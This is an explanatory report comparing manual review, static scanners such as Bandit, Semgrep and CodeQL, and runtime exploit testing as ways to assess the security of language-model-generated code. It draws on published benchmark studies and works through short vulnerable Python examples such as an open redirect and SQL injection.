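# Manual review, static scanning and runtime scanning compared as ways to assess the security of AI-generated code

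## What is being assessed, and what does each method examine?

Language models write a growing share of new software, and some of their code contains security flaws. People check for those flaws in three ways. In manual review, a person reads the code and judges whether it is vulnerable. Common static scanners such as Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for weaknesses in code without running it. Runtime scanning is any method that tests how the running program behaves under hostile input.

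These methods can produce very different results on the same code. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite results from SecurityEval, an early set of security tasks for code-writing models. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. A figure for how insecure a model's code is therefore means little unless the assessment method is also given.

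### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or knock a service offline. A weakness is the general kind of mistake behind it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances" could contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as an exploitable instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of weaknesses. CWE-22, for example, is path traversal, in which a program opens whatever file the user names, so a name containing "/../" can reach files outside the permitted directory.

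CWE entries overlap, so one mistake can fit several of them. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes a C program that reads the number of items in a shopping list from the user and allocates memory for them without checking the number. The missing check counts as improper input validation (CWE-20), improper validation of a quantity (CWE-1284), memory allocation with an excessive size (CWE-789) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). If the user enters a negative number, it also counts as an integer wraparound (CWE-190). A reviewer and a scanner can therefore find the same mistake but record it under different numbers, and anyone comparing their results has to decide whether that counts as agreement.

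Whether a weakness does harm depends on where the program runs and how it is configured. MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Questions & Answers* (2011) defines a weakness as a type of developer error, independent of context. It could become a vulnerability when it is in deployed software, in code that attackers may be able to reach, and "if the conditions are right". A path traversal flaw in a script that only its owner runs exposes only files the owner could already open. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, points out that some flaws can be exploited only with a special setup, so installations of the same product without that setup are unaffected.

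*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, a survey of 246 static analysers by Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), concluded that the vulnerabilities these tools detect are rarely exploitable. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) reports attacks on Python programs, some of them model-generated. No attack succeeded against the suspected weaknesses in three categories: code injection, unrestricted file upload and improper input validation. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

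### The 2021 Copilot study

Research on the security of AI-generated code goes back to 2021. GitHub released Copilot that June, and within about two months Pearce and colleagues published the first systematic test of the security of its code. They wrote 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program that a naive programmer might well complete with a particular weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each and discarded those that would not compile. They found about 40% of the remaining 1,689 programs vulnerable.

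The largest of their three experiments had 54 scenarios in C and Python, covering 18 CWEs from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. It produced 1,084 programs, of which 477 (44%) were vulnerable. The researchers used CodeQL to check the programs from 40 scenarios. They checked the other 14 by hand because the result depended on context that a query could not capture, such as whether a web page displays more of a user's social security number than it should.

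"Asleep at the Keyboard?" classed 40% of the programs Copilot wrote as vulnerable. The study checked each program only for the one CWE its scenario targeted, and counted it as vulnerable only if the flaw was definitely there. A program that assembled a database command unsafely but never sent it to the database therefore passed. Both rules lower the rate. The study also chose scenarios where a mistake was likely, which raises it, so 40% is a rate for risky tasks, not the insecure share of everything Copilot wrote.

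They also left exploitability aside, so in this report's terms they counted weaknesses. In their first worked example, the researchers gave Copilot an unfinished program that generates three random numbers with C's `rand()` and stores them as floating-point numbers. Copilot's completion prints each one into a 32-character buffer. A number of that type can take up 47 characters, so they counted the program as vulnerable to an out-of-bounds write. But on the Linux system they used, `rand()` returns at most 2,147,483,647, which prints in 17 characters, so those lines cannot overflow the buffer. The weakness is still real, because the same lines will overflow if a programmer later gives them large enough numbers.

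### One function, examined three ways

Another of the scenarios asked Copilot for a web function that redirects visitors, but only for the domain example.com. Here is an answer of the kind a model might give, in Python with the Flask web framework:

```python
@app.route("/go")
def go():
    target = request.args.get("target", "")
    host = urlparse(target).hostname
    if host and host.endswith("example.com"):
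        return redirect(target)
    return "Refused", 400
```

The function takes an address from the link, extracts the host name and redirects the browser if that name ends in "example.com". It correctly accepts www.example.com, but it also accepts evilexample.com, a different domain that an attacker could own. The attacker can then send links that begin with the trusted site's name and lead to a copy of its login page. MITRE's *CWE-601* catalogues the result as an open redirect. GitHub's *Incomplete URL substring sanitization*, the documentation for a CodeQL rule, shows nearly the same mistake and a safe version that tests for ".example.com", with a leading dot.

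A reviewer compares the condition with the function's purpose. The task was to admit one domain, but the line admits every name with a certain ending. The reviewer has to notice this difference, which is easy to miss because the line reads almost like the request in English.

A static scanner examines only the text of the code. It may trace the value of `target` from the incoming request, where it originates, to the redirect, where it becomes dangerous, or it may search for host checks written in a form known to be unsafe. Both methods apply a general rule that doesn't account for the code's purpose. Purpose matters here because an open redirect may be intended, as MITRE notes. A search engine, for example, might send visitors to arbitrary addresses.

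A runtime test starts the application, requests `/go?target=https://evilexample.com/` and inspects the response. If the server redirects to evilexample.com, this proves that the attack works. However, the result covers only the inputs tested. If a tester sends only `https://evil.org/`, the application refuses the request and the tester misses the flaw.

In the 2021 study, only CodeQL assessed this scenario, and it found none of Copilot's 18 programs vulnerable. Without a second assessment, it is unclear whether Copilot wrote the check correctly in all 18 programs or CodeQL's query missed at least one error.

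### Forms of runtime scanning

The request for evilexample.com is an exploit test, which someone wrote for one task knowing what could go wrong there. CWEval, the benchmark Santos de Moura and colleagues used, has 119 tasks and uses tests of this kind. A program fails the security check only when it behaves insecurely under the attack input, whatever its source code looks like.

General web scanners have no such knowledge. They go through a running site, submit addresses or attack strings to every input they can find, and look for suspicious responses. According to MITRE's entry on open redirects, such tools may spot a changed destination in the server's reply, but their results depend on test coverage and they may miss custom redirects. If a scanner submitted its own unrelated domain to the function above, the function would reject it and the scanner would report nothing.

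Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs. NIST, the American standards institute, recommends fuzzing and web scanning as separate steps, and its guidance notes that fuzzers can try "an immense number of inputs" with little human supervision. Hermann and colleagues distinguish black-box fuzzing, which generates inputs by rule and ignores the program's internals, from white-box fuzzing, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead down a given path. A white-box fuzzer could produce a host name ending in the eleven characters "example.com", which a black-box fuzzer would hardly ever do. A tester would still need to specify that a redirect to evilexample.com is wrong, because it doesn't cause a crash.

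Sanitizers supply that missing signal for memory errors, such as a write past the end of a buffer. They are checks compiled into a program that report these errors as they happen. They slow the program considerably, and they need something else, often a fuzzer, to provide the inputs. A sanitizer would report nothing on the random-number program, because the overflow never occurs, or on the redirect function, because it contains no memory error.

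### Counting a method's mistakes

To score a method, researchers compare its verdicts with a reference label, the verdict they treat as correct. Whatever a study uses to decide whether a program is secure is its oracle. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, had the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash write web applications for a benchmark called BaxBench. The oracle was a set of exploit tests against the running servers, and the method on trial was the static scanner Semgrep. Their published percentages correspond to these counts for the 166 programs that worked:

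| | An exploit succeeded (vulnerable) | No exploit succeeded (secure) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep raised a flag | 22 | 35 | 57 |
| Semgrep raised no flag | 46 | 63 | 109 |
| Total | 68 | 98 | 166 |

A flag is a scanner's report that a program contains a weakness. The 35 secure programs with a flag are false positives, and the 46 vulnerable programs without one are false negatives. Four rates follow:

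- The base rate is the share of all programs that are vulnerable: 68 of 166, or 41.0%.
- Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable: 22 of 57, or 38.6%.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the scanner flags: 22 of 68, or 32.4%.
- Specificity is the share of secure programs that it leaves unflagged: 63 of 98, or 64.3%.

Precision here is slightly below the base rate, so a flagged program was no more likely to be vulnerable than one picked at random. This is partly because Semgrep most often flags a network setting that the tasks require. The reference label is also limited, since "secure" in this table means only that the benchmark's attacks failed.

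A scanner's precision also depends on the base rate of vulnerable programs. If a scanner has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 84% of its flags are right when 40% of programs are vulnerable, but only about 30% are right when 5% are vulnerable. Its precision will therefore be lower on ordinary code than on a benchmark full of risky tasks.

### Two uses of an assessment

A developer deciding whether to accept a generated program needs a correct verdict on that program, but a researcher comparing how often different models write insecure code can tolerate many wrong verdicts, provided the errors balance out or their frequency is known.

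The table shows that a scanner can closely estimate a model's overall rate of vulnerable programs and still be useless for screening individual ones. Semgrep flagged 34.3% of the programs, and 41.0% were vulnerable, a difference of less than seven points. The two rates were close because the 35 secure programs it flagged nearly offset the 46 vulnerable ones it missed. If Semgrep had been used to decide which programs to accept, 42% of the 109 accepted would have been vulnerable, slightly more than with no screening.

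A researcher who knows a scanner's error rates need not rely on such luck. The share of programs flagged obeys

flag rate = recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

and one can solve this for the base rate. With the scanner of 80% recall and 90% specificity, a flag rate of 38% means that 40% of the programs are vulnerable, however doubtful each single flag may be. The correction requires that the scanner flag vulnerable programs more often than secure ones, and that its error rates hold for the code in question. Semgrep fails the first condition here, with 32.4% against 35.7%, so its near miss on the base rate deserves no credit.

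One successful attack in an exploit test is enough to reject a program. But the share of programs that are successfully attacked is only a lower bound on how often the model writes vulnerable code, because the other programs may have flaws that nobody tested. Careful manual review may be worth the effort for one important program but impractical for a large study, such as that of Santos de Moura and colleagues, who had 380,800 programs to assess.

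### Security and function on the same program

A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so it would score well on any measure of security alone. If the redirect function answered "Refused" to every request, no attack on it would succeed and a scanner would find little to flag. Pearce and colleagues did not test whether Copilot's code did what the prompt asked. If a prompt asked for code to delete a database record and Copilot wrote code to update one, their security verdict stayed the same.

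The fix in GitHub's documentation is a small example of the same problem. Checking that a host ends in ".example.com" blocks evilexample.com, but it also rejects the legitimate host example.com, which has no dot before the name. A functional test with example.com catches this error. The correct check accepts a host that either equals "example.com" or ends in ".example.com".

In one experiment, Lunghi and colleagues passed Semgrep's alerts to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash while it was writing its BaxBench applications. The share of applications that were successfully exploited dropped from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also dropped, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The model had often followed the alert about the network setting, which made its servers unreachable to both users and exploits. The functional-and-secure rate, the share of generated programs that do the task and also pass the security check,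 fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

The share of programs that both work and are secure can't be calculated from separate rates for function and security. If 70% of a model's programs work and 70% are secure, the share that are both could be anything from 40% to 70%. PromSec, a method that rewrites code until a scanner reports fewer problems, is the extreme case in the same study. On another set of tasks, it raised the share of a small Qwen model's programs judged secure from 47.9% to 68.5%, but only 1.4% of the resulting programs worked.

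## How does a static scanner reach a verdict?

A static scanner turns source code into a structure it can search, then applies rules to that structure. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL differ mainly in how much of the program the structure records. This short Flask function, which looks up a user's email address by name, is enough to show the difference:

```python
@app.route("/email")
def email():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
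    query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return str(db.execute(query).fetchone())
```

The function pastes whatever name the visitor sends into a database query. If the visitor sends `' OR '1'='1`, the query's condition becomes true for every user, and the function returns somebody else's email address. This is SQL injection (CWE-89). The usual fix is to pass the name separately, as in `db.execute("SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`, so that the database treats it only as a value.

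### Bandit: checks on the syntax tree

Bandit scans only Python. According to its documentation, it builds an abstract syntax tree from each file and runs small checks on the tree's nodes. The tree represents the code's grammatical structure. For example, it might show that a function contains three statements, that the second is an assignment, and that the right-hand side of that assignment joins two strings and a variable.

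Bandit's SQL injection check, *B608*, looks for strings that resemble SQL commands and that the program assembles from parts. The fourth line contains such a string, so Bandit reports it, but with low confidence. Confidence rises to medium if the string is inside a call to `execute` or `executemany`. In an older copy of Bandit's code, the check moves a few levels up the syntax tree from the string and tests whether it has reached such a call. Here it reaches an assignment, because the call is on the next line.

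That difference in layout can change the verdict, even though the code is equally dangerous either way. Lunghi and colleagues counted only Bandit alerts of medium or higher confidence, so they would have excluded this one.

The check also does not trace where `name` comes from. If the third line read `name = "alice"`, no attacker could influence the command, but Bandit would still report it.

### Semgrep: patterns that look like code

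A Semgrep rule contains a pattern in the language of the program, with placeholders. One short example is Semgrep's *python.flask.security.audit.debug-enabled.debug-enabled*, a rule against leaving Flask's debugging mode on in production, where it leaks sensitive information. The core of the rule is one line:

```
$APP.run(..., debug=True, ...)
```

`$APP` stands for any expression, and each `...` for any sequence of arguments, including none, so the pattern matches both `app.run(debug=True)` and `server.run(port=80, debug=True)`. A second condition limits the rule to code that comes after `import flask`. Because Semgrep compares the pattern with parsed code, it matches code regardless of spacing and doesn't match comments containing the same words. Semgrep's introduction to the tool points out that a plain text search misses code with different spacing and matches such comments.

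The rule still matches only one way of writing the call. If a programmer puts the settings in a dictionary and writes `app.run(**settings)`, no argument named `debug` appears in the call, so the pattern doesn't match. The rule also can't distinguish a program meant for production from one that will only run on a developer's laptop.

### CodeQL: a database of the program

CodeQL does more work before it applies any rule. GitHub's *About CodeQL* describes three steps:

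1. An extractor converts the source files into a database. For a compiled language, it monitors a normal build and copies each file the compiler processes, along with information about names and types. For an interpreted language such as Python, it works directly on the source. A Java database, for example, has one table with a row for every expression and another with a row for every statement.
2. CodeQL runs queries against the database. People write these in a special language, QL.
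3. CodeQL converts the results into messages about the source code. Some point to one place, others to a series of steps through the program.

The database also holds a data flow graph. Its nodes are the parts of the program that carry values, and an edge from one node to another means that a value may pass from the first to the second. For instance, `x || y` ("x or y") may take the value of `x`, so there is an edge from `x` to the whole expression. A query can use this graph to connect the third line of the email function, where the visitor's text comes in, to the fifth, where the program's database runs it.

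### Taint analysis

Taint analysis looks for paths that carry untrusted data from a source to a sink. Tweag (2025), a software consultancy, defines a source as a statement where data from a potentially malicious user originates, and a sink as a statement that consumes it. A sanitizer is an operation that makes the data harmless. The scanner marks data from every source as tainted, follows it through the program, and flags any that reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer.

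In the email function, this takes three steps:

1. `request.args.get("name", "")` is a source, so `name` is tainted. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) gives the same kind of Flask call as an example of untrusted data.
2. The fourth line joins `name` to other text. The result is a new value, and ordinary data flow analysis, which follows only unchanged values, would lose track of it here. As GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains, taint tracking adds edges for values derived from tainted ones. `query` is therefore tainted too.
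3. `db.execute(query)` is a sink, and there is no sanitizer before it. The scanner raises a flag.

In the repaired version, the visitor's text reaches `execute` only as the second argument. A well-written rule treats only the first argument, the command text, as the sink, so it does not flag this code.

Scanners recognise sanitizers by their form. In the sample rule in Semgrep's guide to taint analysis, the output of any function named `sanitize_input` counts as sanitized, whatever that function does. If a model wrote a `sanitize_input` that only removed semicolons, the attack above would still work, but this rule would no longer report it.

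Scanners also differ in how far they follow the data. The free edition of Semgrep tracks taint only within a single function, while tracking it across functions is a paid feature. CodeQL can do either, but whole-program analysis takes more time and computing power, so GitHub advises query writers to narrow the sources and sinks first.

By their documented behaviour, the tools should reach these verdicts on four versions of the email function:

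| Version | Vulnerable? | Bandit's B608 | Taint analysis within one function | Taint analysis across functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed above | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Name handed over separately | No | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Command built and run in a helper function | Yes | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| Name fixed in the program | No | Flag | No flag | No flag |

Bandit has the simplest design, yet it catches the helper version, which taint analysis within one function misses. It catches this version because it doesn't check where the name comes from, which is also why it wrongly flags the last version.

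### Why no scanner is always right

No scanner can give the right answer for every program. Suppose a perfect scanner for SQL injection existed. Take any program P that never touches a database, and write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, calls the vulnerable email function. The new program is vulnerable exactly when P finishes, so the scanner could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

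A scanner that always returns a verdict has to approximate. It can avoid false negatives by flagging every program it can't prove safe, or avoid false positives by flagging only what it can prove vulnerable. Either policy makes the other kind of error more common.

Practical scanners usually accept some false positives and some false negatives to run faster and raise fewer alarms. Semgrep's *Need for speed* (2022) describes finding the undesirable parts of programs as "an impossible task" that has to be combined with practical use. According to Semgrep's documentation, users should expect both kinds of error, for several reasons. The analysis considers every path through a function, even paths that no run can take. Suppose a function reads the visitor's name only in test mode and queries the database only outside test mode. No single run does both, but Semgrep may still connect the two and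 flag the code. Semgrep can also miss real problems because it ignores what `eval`, a command that runs text as code, does to the rest of the program, and it may lose track of data that a program reaches through an array or a pointer.

CodeQL can't trace data through library functions whose source code is unavailable, and it needs extra steps to work out which function a call will reach when the program decides that only at run time.

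But undecidability probably explains few of the errors that scanners make on generated code. The theorem is about programs in general, and a scanner can still be right about every program in a limited class. Many of the programs that researchers test are only a few lines long, and scanners make mistakes on them even though a competent reviewer could judge them in a minute.

### A URL rule that misfires

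One such case involves the task from the previous section, a redirect that should lead only to example.com. The CodeQL rule for URL checks looks for certain insecure uses of `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. GitHub's help page lists `"example.com" in target` as unsafe because it accepts the address evil-example.net/example.com.

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows the rule's verdicts on five implementations. The rule caught two insecure ones, missed two other insecure ones that differed only slightly, and flagged one that was secure. The SecurityEval benchmark uses this rule for one of its tasks, so it would count the two missed programs as safe.

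The following line illustrates how a small change can defeat such a rule. It is an invented example, not one of the five:

```python
if host and host[-11:] == "example.com":
```

The condition `host[-11:] == "example.com"` checks the last eleven characters of the host name, so it accepts exactly the same hosts as `host.endswith("example.com")`, including evilexample.com. A rule that searches for `endswith` would miss it. The same rule would also flag a secure program that tests `host.endswith("example.com")` and then, on the next line, rejects any longer name without a dot before `example.com`.

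Peng and colleagues were arguing for exploit tests and picked these examples to show the rule failing. The five programs prove that both kinds of error occur on very similar code, but they can't show how often. GitHub rates the rule's precision as "high", which may well be fair for the code people usually write.

Even a rare variant can affect a comparison between models. If a new model used slices more often than `endswith`, the rule would flag less of its code, and the model would look safer without being safer.

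### Why generated code causes extra trouble

Static scanners work best on complete programs, but researchers often give them isolated snippets. Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark took vulnerable code from open-source projects. When Peng and colleagues ran the benchmark's own static analyser on the 1,916 vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562 (29%), so treating unflagged code as secure would have meant accepting the other 1,354. They attribute the misses to incomplete snippets, whose syntax errors and missing dependencies made them hard for the analyser to process.

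Tools differ in how well they handle incomplete code. CodeQL relies on a build for compiled languages, so a C program that doesn't compile may leave it with nothing to analyse. Semgrep (2021) advertises that its tool can run on incomplete code. But according to Semgrep's documentation, its data flow analysis ignores constructs it doesn't support and continues without failing. The user then sees an ordinary result, with no sign that part of the program went unexamined. In one experiment, Lunghi and colleagues discarded candidate programs that didn't parse, because a scanner reports nothing on them and they would otherwise have counted as clean.

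Web frameworks cause similar gaps. Flask programs read a visitor's input from `request.args`, while programs in aiohttp, another Python framework, read it from `request.query`. If a taint rule lists only the Flask form as a source, the scanner doesn't recognize the input in an aiohttp program and reports nothing, however dangerous the code is. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which covers 14 frameworks in six languages, gives static scanners' need for explicit framework support as one reason for using exploits instead.

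Sometimes no rule exists for the flaw. The Semgrep rule set that Lunghi and colleagues used contains 225 rules, but only 11 of them interrupted a model during their experiments with three models and three benchmarks. Some flaws are also hard to express as a rule. For example, a web page might show any invoice to anyone who enters its number. Every line of its code may look normal, but a permission check is missing. To write a rule for this flaw, someone would have to specify who is allowed to see which invoices, and that differs between applications.

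Finally, the rules don't depend on what the code is for. BaxBench instructs the model to start its web server on the address 0.0.0.0, so the server accepts connections from every network the machine is attached to. The benchmark needs this because each application runs in an isolated container and the tests come from outside it.

Semgrep's most frequent alert on BaxBench comes from the rule `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host`, which flags this setting. The rule's entry in Semgrep's registry warns that the setting could expose the server publicly and lists the rule's confidence as high. The warning is accurate, and the setting might be a real mistake on a laptop in a café, but on BaxBench the server has to be exposed, so the flag is a false positive. The scanner can't distinguish the two situations from the program's text, because the difference lies in the instructions, which it never receives.

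Bandit's documentation describes a similar check, *B104*, which looks for the string "0.0.0.0" regardless of what the program is for. When Lunghi and colleagues had models repair their BaxBench applications according to Bandit's reports, the models changed that address, and hardly any of the applications worked afterwards.

### What static scanning does well

Some static scanners are fast enough to run while a model is writing code. Semgrep gains speed by analysing one file at a time and skipping files that can't contain a match. Lunghi and colleagues ran it after every line a model wrote, if the code so far was valid Python. They ruled out CodeQL because it builds a database, which makes it too slow for this use.

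Even quick scans add up when they run on every line. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash took 1.2 to 3.0 seconds to write a program on its own, and 3.4 to 9.6 times as long when Semgrep checked each line and the researchers restarted the model after an alert. A single scan of the finished program avoids nearly all of that delay.

The results are also repeatable. One of Semgrep's stated design principles is that the same input gives the same output. Repeatability makes it easy to check a published result or compare two models under identical conditions, as long as the rules stay the same. Rule sets change over time, so Lunghi and colleagues used a frozen copy.

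Each flag identifies the line and the rule that triggered it. A taint finding also shows the route from source to sink, so a developer can see which step to fix. Semgrep shows only one route even when several lead to the same sink. If a developer fixes that one, the next scan may report another, so it helps to rerun the scanner after each repair.

Static scanning's coverage of code that rarely runs is the advantage that is hardest to match with testing. Vero and colleagues, who chose exploits for their own benchmark, acknowledge that static analysis can reason about all possible execution paths, while tests may leave some unexplored. For example, the email function might normally read addresses from a cache and build its unsafe database command only when the cache is down. Tests run with a working cache would never trigger the flaw, but a scanner examines the whole file, so Bandit's check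 would flag the command just as it does in the original function.

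## How often are static scanners wrong about generated code?

In published studies of generated code, scanners' recall, the share of vulnerable programs they flag, ranges from 4% to 94%. Their precision, the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, ranges from 39% to 96%. Most of these studies use the same few scanners, so differences between scanners explain only part of the spread.

The errors matter because much research on generated code relies on scanner results without checking them. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) surveyed nine studies of generated code published in leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used a static scanner such as CodeQL, Bandit or SonarQube, and four of those included no manual inspection.

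### 1,080 programs labelled by hand

Firouzi and Ghafari then compared two scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, with human judgement. They used Python programs from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its own code. They kept 108 tasks, each designed around one CWE from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, with ten programs per task. One reviewer read all 1,080 programs and decided whether each contained the CWE its task targeted. A second reviewer checked one program per task and almost always agreed with the first.

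The reviewers judged 39% of the programs vulnerable and 61% secure. Semgrep classed 60% as secure, and CodeQL classed 80% as secure. Semgrep's overall share is almost the same as the reviewers'.

The match disappears when the verdicts are compared program by program. CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67, and Semgrep had 0.54 and 0.52. The counts behind these rates can be rebuilt. If 39% of 1,080 programs are vulnerable, that is about 421. CodeQL flagged 34% of them, or 143. Those 143 make up 67% of its flags, so it raised about 214 flags in all, and 71 of them were false positives. The same steps give Semgrep's counts:

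| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, flagged | 143 | 227 |
| Vulnerable, not flagged | 278 | 194 |
| Secure, flagged | 71 | 210 |
| Secure, not flagged | 588 | 449 |
| All programs classed as secure | 866 (80%) | 643 (60%) |
| Correct verdicts | 731 (68%) | 676 (63%) |

Semgrep flagged 437 programs, close to the 421 that were vulnerable, but 404 of its verdicts were wrong. The totals are close because its 210 false positives nearly offset its 194 false negatives. The published rates are rounded, so each count may be off by a few programs.

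Even the share of correct verdicts overstates how well the scanners work. Because 61% of these programs are secure, a tool that never flagged anything would be right that often. Semgrep's accuracy is less than two percentage points higher, and CodeQL's is about seven points higher. The programs without a flag matter most to a developer deciding what to accept. Of those, 30% were vulnerable with Semgrep and 32% with CodeQL, compared with 39% of all the programs.

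The paper's text gives agreement rates of 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL, but its table implies about 62% to 64% for Semgrep and 67% to 68% for CodeQL. Those ranges already allow for rounding in the published recall, precision and base rate. The same published figures also reproduce the 60% and 80% that the scanners classed as secure, so the table is probably right and the stated agreement rates are probably wrong. If so, CodeQL has the higher agreement rate, not Semgrep.

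The false positives are less certain than the false negatives. The reviewers looked only for the targeted CWE, so a program they labelled secure may contain some other flaw. Both scanners often reported findings outside the target CWE, and nobody checked whether those were right. The paper doesn't specify whether such a finding counted as a flag:

- If it did, some of the false positives may be correct reports of a different flaw, and the scanners' true precision would be higher. But some of the hits would be undeserved, because a scanner could get credit for a vulnerable program after flagging something else in it.
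- If only findings under the target CWE counted, the false positives are real mistakes about that CWE. But a scanner that found the right mistake and filed it under a neighbouring number would be recorded as having missed it.

The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because ten answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. If a scanner lacks the rule for a flaw they share, it can miss that flaw in all ten.

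One flaw the scanners missed was in code meant to redirect users only to example.com. GPT-4o's code checked the address with a regular expression but never checked the host name itself. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass this check, but the browser goes to evil.com because the part before the @ is only a user name. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure.

### Flags compared with attacks and tests

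Lunghi and colleagues compared scanner flags with three other oracles. BaxBench attacks each application with exploits. SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks, has security tests for each task. For RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks, a language model judged whether each program contained an exploitable vulnerability, and its verdicts are themselves open to dispute. The researchers looked only at programs that worked, and counted a program as flagged if Semgrep or Bandit raised at least one alert. The last column below follows from their published rates:

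| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 35.7% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 30.8% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
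| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 86.1% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 69.6% |

A scanner's precision means little without the base rate, the share of programs that are vulnerable. On SecEvalPlus, 80% of the flags on Qwen2.5-72B's programs were correct, but 81.1% of all its working programs were vulnerable, so flagging programs at random would have been correct slightly more often. The same was true of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications, where precision was 38.6% and the base rate 41.0%.

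There is a quick test for whether a flag carries any information. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of secure programs that the scanner flags. Then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

and a little algebra shows that this is greater than b exactly when r is greater than f. A flag is therefore informative only if the scanner flags vulnerable programs more often than secure ones. The flags on DeepSeek's BaxBench applications fail this test, but only by about three points. With 166 programs, a gap that small could easily be chance, so they weren't misleading so much as empty.

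On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed the security tests, and the scanners flagged about one in twenty of those. Many of the weaknesses these tasks target have no pattern in the code that a rule could match. The precision figures for this benchmark rest on very few flags: 12 for DeepSeek, 15 for Qwen2.5-72B and 6 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. For DeepSeek, precision appears to be 13 points above the base rate, but that means 9 correct flags when flagging at random would have given about 7.

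The high recall on RiskyPy comes largely from its task selection. The benchmark includes only tasks that a small model could solve and for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. The scanners also flagged most of the secure programs. With DeepSeek, they caught 94% of the vulnerable programs by flagging 90% of all programs, including 86% of those the model judge considered safe.

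Lunghi and colleagues' data support their conclusion that flags are barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code, but only for Semgrep and Bandit on these benchmarks. Flags were more informative in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, where Semgrep flagged 54% of the vulnerable programs and 32% of the secure ones, and CodeQL flagged 34% and 11%. A CodeQL flag raised the chance that a program was vulnerable from 39% to 67%.

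Several differences could explain this. Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because it was slow, and they acknowledge that more precise data flow analysis might have changed their results. On BaxBench, the rule about network addresses flags applications that follow their instructions. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked each program for one known CWE, which is closer to what a scanner's rules describe than testing whether an attack succeeds.

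### SecurityEval and CyberSecEval

Earlier benchmarks had produced very different estimates. In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) gave 130 Python prompts covering 75 CWEs to Copilot and the open-source model InCoder. They counted a scanner's alarm only if its CWE number matched the one the prompt targeted.

| | CodeQL | Bandit | Manual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 24 (18.46%) | 14 (10.77%) | 96 (73.84%) |
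| InCoder | 20 (15.38%) | 12 (9.23%) | 88 (67.69%) |

These percentages are shares of all 130 programs, so 18.46% isn't CodeQL's recall. Calculating recall would require knowing how many of the 24 programs CodeQL flagged were among the 96 that the researchers found vulnerable. Even if every alarm was correct, CodeQL caught only 24 of those 96 (25%), and Bandit only 14 (15%).

Part of the shortfall may come from labeling. SecurityEval has separate tasks for hard-coded passwords (CWE-259) and hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), so a scanner that reported a password as CWE-798 would get no credit on a CWE-259 task. Another part probably comes from the benchmark's breadth. Siddiq and Santos took 36 prompts from examples in CodeQL's documentation, but they wrote 45 themselves to cover CWEs that their other sources lacked. Those CWEs include missing lock checks and off-by-one errors, which are hard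 to describe in a general rule.

A year later, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2023) reported far better results in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*. Their detector used 189 rules to cover 50 CWEs in eight languages. They labelled 50 completions per language by hand and measured a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%.

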